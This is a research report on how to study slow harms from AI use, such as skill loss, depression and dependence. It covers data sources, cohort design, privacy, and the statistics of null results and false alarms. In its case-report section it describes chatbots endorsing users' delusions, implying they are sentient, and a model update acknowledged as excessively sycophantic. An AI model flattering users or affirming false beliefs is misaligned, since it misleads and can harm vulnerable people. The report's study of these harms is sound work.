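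Surveys are more useful when researchers can link them to official records. Handa and colleagues cite the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that half of the workers in Danish occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT by late 2023. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of workers to Danish records of pay and hours and found that chatbots had no significant effect on either. Pay is a poor measure of unaided skill, but the same approach could work with exam results or medical records.

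### Employers, hospitals and schools

Employers can often see both how much their staff use AI and how much work they produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. These findings don't show what the employees could do without the agents.

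Junior roles also made up a smaller share of the technical positions Anthropic was hiring for. If the same happens at other firms, some people may never learn a skill because nobody hires them to practise it. They would not appear in any employer's records, so a study of people failing to learn skills should recruit participants before they enter the profession.

Other firms will soon have similar data. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced reports that show employers what work is done with Claude and where, and surveys of the people doing it. A firm could use these reports to measure dose and add a yearly supervised test, without which it would have no suitable outcome.

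*Clinical quality registers* are databases to which hospitals report their procedures so that they can compare results. They contain detailed outcomes but often don't record whether AI was on. Without that information, the American colonoscopy study could not examine doctors' unaided skill. Adding a yes-or-no field for AI use would be an easy improvement, and most useful in hospitals that still do some procedures without AI.

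School exams are probably the best routine measure of unaided performance. Nearly everybody takes them, invigilators supervise them, and marks exist from before ChatGPT. To add a measure of dose, researchers could ask schools when they introduced an AI tool and link those dates to exam results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 schools introduce an AI tutor and 100 similar schools don't, with 150 pupils in each school taking the same exam. If the intraclass correlation is 0.05 after adjusting for earlier marks, the design effect is:

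1 + 149 × 0.05 = 8.45

The 15,000 pupils in each group then provide about as much information as 1,775 independent pupils, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. If the tutor harms only the 30% of pupils who ask it for answers, and lowers their marks by 0.3 standard deviations, the average will fall by 0.09, so even this serious harm would be at the limit of what the study could detect. With records of individual pupils' use, researchers could look at that minority separately.

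Pupils in the other 100 schools may also use chatbots at home, which would shrink the difference further. National trends are even harder to interpret. If an exam board sets its grade boundaries so that a similar share of pupils pass each year, a nationwide fall in skill may not show up in the grades. Comparing schools in the same year avoids this problem.

National health registers can follow almost everyone for decades. In the Nordic countries, each resident has a personal number that researchers can use, with permission, to link records of illness, education and work. But the registers don't record how much people use AI, and they miss people who never seek treatment. They could help researchers study depression, but not an accountant's loss of skill. Their best use would be to follow a cohort whose AI use had been measured elsewhere.

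### Which designs are feasible

The following verdicts are this report's judgement. "Feasible with linkage" means the records would be adequate if researchers could link them to the dose or outcome data they lack.

| Data | Track changes in use | Effect of a rollout on results with AI | Effect of a rollout on unaided skill | Emulated trial of heavier and lighter use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
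| AI companies' logs | Feasible now | Feasible with linkage | Feasible with linkage | Feasible with linkage |
| Public conversations | Feasible now | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| Donated conversations | Feasible now | Not feasible | Not feasible | Feasible with linkage |
| National surveys | Feasible now | Not feasible | Not feasible | Feasible now |
| Employer records | Feasible now | Feasible now | Feasible with linkage | Feasible with linkage |
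| Clinical quality registers | Not feasible | Feasible now | Feasible now if they identify AI-free procedures | Feasible with linkage |
| School results | Not feasible | Not feasible | Feasible with linkage | Feasible with linkage |
| National health registers | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible | Feasible with linkage |

The easiest studies of performance with AI use rollouts where outcomes are routinely recorded. Such rollouts are harder to use for studying lost skills, because most routine outcomes come from people who have access to the tool. The best opportunities for studying lost skills are supervised exams and registers that identify work done without AI.

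Surveys are already good enough for rough emulated trials of mood, and perhaps of dependence if they include questions about failed attempts to cut down. They are unsuitable for studying skills unless they include a test. Researchers can use companies' logs to see whether people are delegating more or having more emotional conversations, but they can't establish harm without outcome data from another source. With that data, the logs would be one of the most valuable sources in the table, because they measure dose so well.

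### Who controls access

A university can run its own survey, but it needs a company's cooperation to analyse that company's logs. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with environmental and drug research, where governments require companies to report data that independent researchers can use. They call for compulsory data sharing and for registries of AI exposure.

The most relevant voluntary scheme is a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2026 with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, Claude answered them, and the teams received only totals and descriptions of groups. Anthropic could check the researchers' work for accuracy and for private, confidential or dangerous information, but it could not block an unwelcome finding. The Stanford team found that more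 than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

The pilot could not have supported a cohort study. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that each study drew a new random sample, so researchers could not follow anyone from one study to the next. The samples and the earlier analysis by Handa and colleagues both excluded business customers.

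The researchers also could not read the conversations, so mistakes were hard to catch. According to the appendix, a question that asks for a problem in every conversation will produce problems even where little was wrong. An investigator who used such a question to count signs of dependence would find too many. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's users.

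Anthropic already has permission for a simple kind of follow-up. Under its terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026, it may combine a person's answers with summaries of their Claude use. If the person takes part in more than one study, it may also analyse their answers together to see how their views change. Repeating the interviews and adding a test taken without AI help would make this follow-up much closer to a cohort study.

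Outside evaluators have recently gained much deeper access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

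These organisations mainly study what AI models can do, how they behave and how they work internally. They might find worrying patterns in a company's user data, but they would still lack test scores and medical records, so their access can't replace a study of users.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some companies' data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The research must concern risks to society as a whole, such as serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

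This right applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service, or if the chatbot is part of a designated platform or search engine. In 2024, for example, the Commission used the Act to demand information about generative AI in Microsoft's Bing. The list of designated services changes, so researchers should check it before planning a study. Depression and dependence seem to fit the Act's idea of harm to well-being, but it would be harder to argue that a loss of bookkeeping skill does.

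The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 mainly to sensitive uses such as marking exams and choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

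Even when these duties begin, they will leave large gaps. An ordinary chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, and a provider can monitor how well its product works without testing what users can do without it. The Act separately requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but if a user's skill fades over three years, there is no obvious date on which to report it.

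### When logs disappear

Researchers can lose data while they wait for access, because companies and users delete old conversations. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic can keep conversations for up to five years if users allow it to train on them. It kept its existing 30-day retention period for users who refuse.

Five years is too short for a harm that takes ten years to appear. The difference between the two groups could also bias a study, because people who refuse may be more cautious about AI in other ways. Researchers should therefore ask participants to export their histories at enrolment and at regular intervals, so that the study doesn't depend on a company's rules.

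### The smallest useful new dataset

A fairly small study could supply all five missing elements for one profession. Accounting would suit it because one supervised test could cover tasks that many accountants share. The proposal is original to this report and has four parts.

Participants would share their AI logs, with labels showing which tasks they had delegated. Every year, they would take a supervised test without AI and answer a short questionnaire about dependence. The cohort would include frequent delegators, light users and non-users. At enrolment, researchers would ask everyone for permission to link their data later to professional exam results, employment records and health registers.

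Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups would take about 800 people in each, if first and last test scores had a correlation of 0.7 and researchers adjusted for the first. If 90% of participants returned each year for three years, the number to enrol in each group would be:

800 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1,100

Three groups would therefore need about 3,300 people. It would take more people if heavy delegators differed greatly from the others at the start, because adjusting for those differences would reduce the study's statistical power.

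Non-users would be the hardest group to recruit, but any who later started using AI would provide valuable baseline scores. Researchers could look for non-users in firms that have not yet approved AI tools, where whether people use AI depends less on personal preference.

Researchers have to ask participants at the start of the study for permission to link their data to official records later. After three years, the people who have left will be the hardest to contact, and they may be the ones whose skills or health suffered most. Researchers could still use the records to learn whether these people had passed a professional exam, changed jobs or received treatment for depression. They could then check whether those who left had fared differently from those who stayed, although the records would not replace the missing test scores.

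### Protecting participants' privacy

A cohort study conflicts with the usual way of making chat data safe to publish. Anthropic's standard for the pilot was that nobody should be able to single out one person from any combination of details, match the data to information held elsewhere, or draw specific conclusions about an individual. A cohort study needs a separate record for each person and has to match that record to other data, so its data can't meet this standard while researchers are using them.

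Instead, researchers would have to limit who can use the records. One organisation could hold names and contact details, and another could hold test scores and records of AI use, identified by a code. Analysts would work on a secure computer and take away only tables. Statistical agencies already use similar arrangements for health and tax records. Employers should never see an individual's score, because an accountant who might lose a job over a bad result would have good reason not to take part.

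Tables can also reveal private information if a group is very small. For the pilot, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group, which would make such links less likely.

Higher minimum group sizes protect people's privacy but can hide rare harms. The study of ChatGPT's heavy users found that a small number of people accounted for much of the emotional use. If 300 people in a sample showed a worrying pattern and the rules suppressed any group smaller than 500, the published results would omit them. The minimum should apply only to what researchers publish, so that they can still study these people inside the secure system.

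Conversations also contain private information about people who never agreed to take part, such as a patient or an unhappy spouse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may disclose more in free text than they meant to. Collecting labels instead of the text would greatly reduce this risk.

Mitchell and colleagues also mention a protection called *local differential privacy*, in which the device adds random noise to its data before sending anything. It might report 13 delegated hours when the true figure is 10. If the noise varies as much as people's true hours do, the reliability of the recorded dose falls to 0.5. Researchers can correct for this more accurately than for faulty memories, because they know exactly how much the noise varies, but the study would still need about twice as many people.

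Participants may change their minds during a study. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *dynamic consent*, which lets people review and change their permissions instead of signing a single form. Someone might stop sharing chats but keep taking the annual test. The study would then be missing part of their dose record but could still measure their outcome.

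## When a finding is a warning and when a null result reassures

A cohort study that starts today will need years to produce results, and in the meantime people will keep reporting individual cases in which AI seems to have done harm. Evidence about radiation also began with individual cases. Little and colleagues recount that reports of reddened skin and other immediate effects appeared within a year of the discovery of X-rays in 1895, and that Thomas Edison was among those affected. A few years later, a worker at an X-ray tube factory developed skin cancer. Large cohorts that could relate risk to dose came only decades afterwards.

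Those first cases suggested which organ to examine and which workers to follow, but nobody could have used them to calculate how many people X-rays would harm, or at what dose.

### What case reports can show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. A cohort study could record all of these measures.

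None of these percentages is a rate of harm. Moore and colleagues looked for people who felt harmed and left out logs with no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 showed some. They also had no logs from unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much.

A larger collection has similar limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of them, and in about half of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The clinicians agreed only moderately on who had delusions (a kappa of 0.52), because the accounts were short and written after the event. Some of Moore and colleagues' chat logs came through the same support group, so the two studies may include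 some of the same people and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues caution that the cluster may just reflect growing use. The support group's form also opened in August 2025, and people were probably more likely to report recent events than old ones. A cohort with records of model versions could test whether the update mattered.

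Dividing 185 by the number of chatbot users would not give a rate either. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2 in every 10,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to AI. That would be 180,000 ChatGPT users a year, and some of them would, by coincidence, have been talking to it intensively just beforehand. But most people whom chatbots harm will never hear of the form.

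Medical records at least cover a known number of patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, which found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. That is 0.07%, but it isn't a rate of harm among users, because the 54,000 include patients who never used a chatbot and the search could find only what staff had written down. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on one patient, suggests that clinicians ask which models patients use, how often and for what, which would give a rough measure of dose in their notes.

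### Two warnings about thyroid cancer

Reports of more thyroid cancer in children followed the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The reports after Chernobyl were a correct warning of harm from radiation, but those after Fukushima were probably a false alarm.

Thyroid cancer normally affects about one child in a million each year. Baverstock and Williams (2006), in *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On*, recount that by 1990 medical authorities in Belarus and Ukraine knew it was becoming more common, especially near the reactor. When reports reached Western journals in 1992, many scientists were sceptical. *A Search for Causes of Rising Incidence of Differentiated Thyroid Cancer* adds that a dozen international experts attributed the rise to mass screening and a lack of iodine in local diets.

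Swedish studies had found no significant risk of thyroid cancer in patients given radioactive iodine for medical reasons. The sceptics could cite this null result, but the studies included almost no children, whose thyroids are far more sensitive to radiation. In 1996 a United Nations scientific committee accepted that the increase was real and that radioactive iodine had largely caused it. A case-control study, which compares the past exposure of people with and without a disease, settled the question in 2005. By then there were an estimated 4,000 cases among people exposed as children.

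The doctors in Belarus could trust a fairly small number of cases because the disease was so rare and the effect so large. In some areas the excess relative risk (ERR) had reached about 200 by 1995, so the accident had caused almost every case there. Lapses of skill and low mood are common, so a few cases of either will never be as convincing.

After Fukushima, doctors examined children's thyroids with very sensitive ultrasound and found many more cancers than expected. The same UN committee concluded that the screening had revealed abnormalities that were already there (UN Information Service, 2021). Some epidemiologists disagree, and *Demonstrating the undermining of science and health policy* compares the argument to the one over Belarus in the 1990s.

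Looking harder for harm from AI could produce a similar increase. In the Danish study, mentions of harmful chatbot use rose over time, and its lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks this was partly because staff had become more aware of the problem. An employer that starts testing how well accountants work without software will also discover weaknesses that nobody had measured before. The remedy is to examine heavy and light users equally closely, because an increase that comes only from looking harder should then appear in both groups.

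### How an average can hide a rare harm

The Swedish studies provided little information about children, and a study's average can provide just as little about a small group of vulnerable adults. In Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial of AI use and depression, frequent users' scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 questionnaire changed by 0.18 points less than other people's (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59).

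Suppose that AI made 2% of frequent users worse by 10 points, enough to turn moderate symptoms into severe ones, and had no effect on the others. The average would rise by:

0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points

An increase of 0.2 is well inside the interval. The upper limit of 0.59 would allow even more people to be affected:

| Worsening in each person affected | Share of frequent users who could be affected |
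| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 11.8% |
| 10 points | 5.9% |
| 15 points | 3.9% |

These shares assume that AI has no effect on everyone else. If it improved their scores by half a point, about 10% of frequent users could be 10 points worse without pushing the average above 0.59.

Perlis and colleagues looked for groups in which the effect differed and found no significant evidence of any (P = 0.81). But only about 470 frequent users are likely to have returned for the later surveys, and 2% of 470 is about nine people. They accept that they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people. Their conclusion that AI is unlikely to worsen depression in most American adults is compatible with serious harm to a few.

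Counting the people who get much worse is a better way to find a rare harm than comparing averages. Suppose the scores of 3% of frequent users and 1% of other people worsen by at least 10 points. A study would need about 760 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If changes in score have a standard deviation of 5 points, it would need about 9,800 in each group to detect the same harm as a 0.2-point difference in average change.

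A study can find no cases of a harm even when the harm exists. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its frequency is roughly 3 ÷ n. A study of 10,000 users with no cases could therefore miss a harm that affects 3 in 10,000, which would be 270,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

### Stating what a null result excludes

Researchers who find no significant effect should state the largest harm their study excludes, for whom, and over what period. For the depression study, the statement would be that frequent AI use did not raise the average PHQ-9 score by more than 0.59 points among American adults who answered a later survey, over less than seven months. This finding does not cover teenagers, people who dropped out, or people who have used AI for five years. The 0.59-point limit accounts only for chance, so bias from the 84% who did not return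 could make the true limit higher.

Whether 0.59 points is reassuring depends on how large a harm would matter. If researchers had decided beforehand that an average rise of 1 point would be worrying, this result would exclude it, but if they had chosen half a point, the study would be inconclusive.

The follow-up period is the easiest part of a null result to forget. Baverstock and Williams point out that in 1965, twenty years after the atomic bombings, researchers had found significant increases among survivors only in leukaemia and thyroid cancer, and the general view of the future was reassuring. Researchers did not detect a significant increase in solid cancers until 1974.

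### Repeated looks and multiple outcomes

Some warnings come from chance alone. A cohort study will probably analyse its results every year, and each analysis is another opportunity for a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the risk of at least one significant result when there is no real effect and researchers test accumulating data at the 5% level each time:

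| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm | Level to use at each look to keep the total at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |

The last column gives *sequential limits*, stricter thresholds that account for repeated testing. They work only if researchers decide in advance how many times they will test the data.

Pocock applied stricter significance limits for repeated looks at the data to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. At the last of five looks, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other. The difference met the usual 5% threshold but not the stricter limit of 1.58%, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. If a study of accountants first found a skill gap at the 4% level in its fifth year, that result should be treated the same way.

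Testing many outcomes is riskier still. With 20 independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeated looks at the same outcome carry less risk because each analysis reuses most of the earlier data. But Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, warns that stopping as soon as a result becomes significant exaggerates the effect, since researchers are more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate upwards.

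The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 outcomes would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%. That would require almost twice as many people for the same power. *Preregistration* requires fewer people. Researchers publish a dated plan before seeing the data, naming one main outcome, the measure of dose, the lag and how many times they will analyse the data. They can still examine the other 19 outcomes, but only as leads for further research. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, also recommends that an independent committee examine the accumulating data. Participants and researchers who see early results may change their behaviour.

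Searching for vulnerable people can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues note that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup, but that badly designed subgroup analyses are unreliable. An analyst who divides users by age, sex, job, diagnosis and favourite chatbot will soon have run 20 tests. It would be better to name beforehand one or two groups that the case reports already give some reason to worry about, such as people with a history of psychosis.

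The best check on a surprising result is *replication*, repeating the analysis in a separate population. If the first cohort produces one false alarm among 20 outcomes, testing only that outcome in a second cohort has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant effect in the same direction by luck. But replication does not remove a bias that both studies share. If lonely people use chatbots more in both populations, both cohorts will show the same false link.

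### Grounds for inferring cause

Even when chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, researchers still have to judge whether AI caused it. They often start from nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, during the debate about smoking. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* stresses that Hill did not intend them as strict rules. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* adds that he never meant people to use them to dismiss a possible cause. Four of them are especially relevant to AI, as is a fifth test, which looks at what happens when exposure stops.

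*Timing* is the only criterion that every real cause must meet, because a cause must come before its effect. For AI, this order is hard to establish from surveys, since chatbot use may cause distress but distress may also lead people to use chatbots. It is much easier to establish when an employer introduces a tool on a known date and has tested staff beforehand.

*Dose-response* means that harm increases with exposure. This pattern is convincing evidence of harm from radiation, but weaker evidence for AI, where moderate use may help people and heavy use may harm them. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* cites earlier research in which short interactions were associated with better well-being, while some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence. If five hours of use a week raised a well-being score by 3 points and 20 hours lowered it by 3, a study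 with equal numbers of both kinds of user would find no average difference between users and non-users. Researchers should compare several levels of use, chosen in advance. Even a clear gradient wouldn't prove harm, because the loneliest people may use chatbots most.

*Consistency* is also difficult to judge, because AI products differ so much. A tutor that gives hints and a chatbot that gives answers may have different effects on the same pupils, so conflicting studies can both be right. Hill gave more weight to similar results from very different methods than to similar results from repeating one method. A fall in supervised exam marks after a rollout, together with a similar fall in a randomised trial, would be stronger evidence than two surveys that agreed.

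The case about skills is strongest on *mechanism*, since people need practice to learn. But a plausible mechanism can mislead. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved pupils' skills, although a simple argument from lost practice implies the opposite. Before Chernobyl, scientists widely believed that radioactive iodine carried little risk of thyroid tumours.

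*Reversal after stopping* is potentially much more useful for AI than for radiation, because nobody can take back a dose of radiation. If unaided skill returns after a month without the tool and falls again when the tool comes back, AI is a likely cause of the decline. Researchers should choose the stopping date at random, because people often quit when they feel worst and would have improved anyway. A lack of recovery proves little, since someone who never learnt a skill won't acquire it by giving up AI.

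### The dispute over acting early

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI developers and researchers have neglected skill loss and addiction. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found that only 10 of about 18,000 in 2025 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. They found two on addiction and none on skill loss. They suggest this is partly because these harms are hard to identify early, companies have little financial incentive to discourage use, and academic research tends to follow the industry's priorities. They want AI products that encourage users to think and take breaks, backed by public information and regulation.

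Their count is good evidence of neglect at those conferences, though a keyword search can miss papers and much of the relevant research appears in medical and education journals. It isn't evidence that the harms are large. Li and colleagues argue more carefully that a harm that is hard to see deserves a suitable study and should not get lower priority because of the uncertainty.

The Danish study can't establish cause, but Østergaard thinks researchers know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia, and wants governments to regulate chatbots now. Østergaard notes that countries took about 20 years to begin regulating social media to protect mental health.

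Margondai and colleagues are much less convinced about skill loss. In July 2026 they described the evidence from real workplaces as one contested study of endoscopists, lessons from aviation, and small or correlational findings. They contrasted this with an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That association may partly reflect people giving up their computers as their memory fails. Margondai and colleagues consider the question open, and note that generative AI could be different because a chatbot can compose a whole argument, while a calculator only does the arithmetic.

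Much of this dispute is about how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 10 units of harm if the danger is real, but does 1 unit of harm itself either way. It is worth adopting if the probability of danger is above 10%, which is far less certainty than a scientist would want before claiming a discovery. If the safeguard does 8 units of harm, the probability has to exceed 80%. An hour of practice without AI each week does little harm. Removing AI from colonoscopy could do a lot, because Dominitz and colleagues found that having it available raised the detection of precancerous growths.

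Alarm also causes harm. Baverstock and Williams describe how fear of radiation and forced evacuation after Chernobyl led to psychological illness and heavier drinking and smoking. A warning that chatbots cause psychosis could frighten people away from a tool that helps them, including the Danish patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The following scale is a proposal, since no agreed standard exists for the slow harms of AI:

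| Evidence | What would qualify | Reasonable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Case reports, or one study without a good comparison group | Record cases in a standard form, warn people at obvious risk and start a cohort |
| Moderate | A preregistered result replicated in a separate population, or randomised trials showing short-term harm | Adopt cheap, reversible safeguards, such as regular practice without AI or tutors that give hints first |
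| Strong | Similar results from different methods, including a trial or staged rollout, with harm that lasts | Require safeguards by law or professional rules, such as periodic unaided tests for surgeons |

The more severe a possible harm, the less evidence a warning should need. A possible suicide justifies a warning on weaker evidence than a possible decline in bookkeeping, particularly when the warning is easy to issue and applies to few people. For the same reason, a monitoring system can use a looser threshold than a scientific paper. A 14% chance of a false alarm is tolerable if the alarm only leads to a closer look, but too high if it leads to a ban.

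Companies could make the first row far more informative. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm. Researchers would also need to know how many people used each model and for how long to turn those reports into rates.

Any safeguard based on weak or moderate evidence should have a review date and a stated result that would end it. A hospital that introduces AI-free days to protect its doctors' skills could decide at the start to drop them if two years of tests rule out a skill loss larger than an agreed amount. Introducing the days in some departments before others would provide the comparison group needed for that decision.
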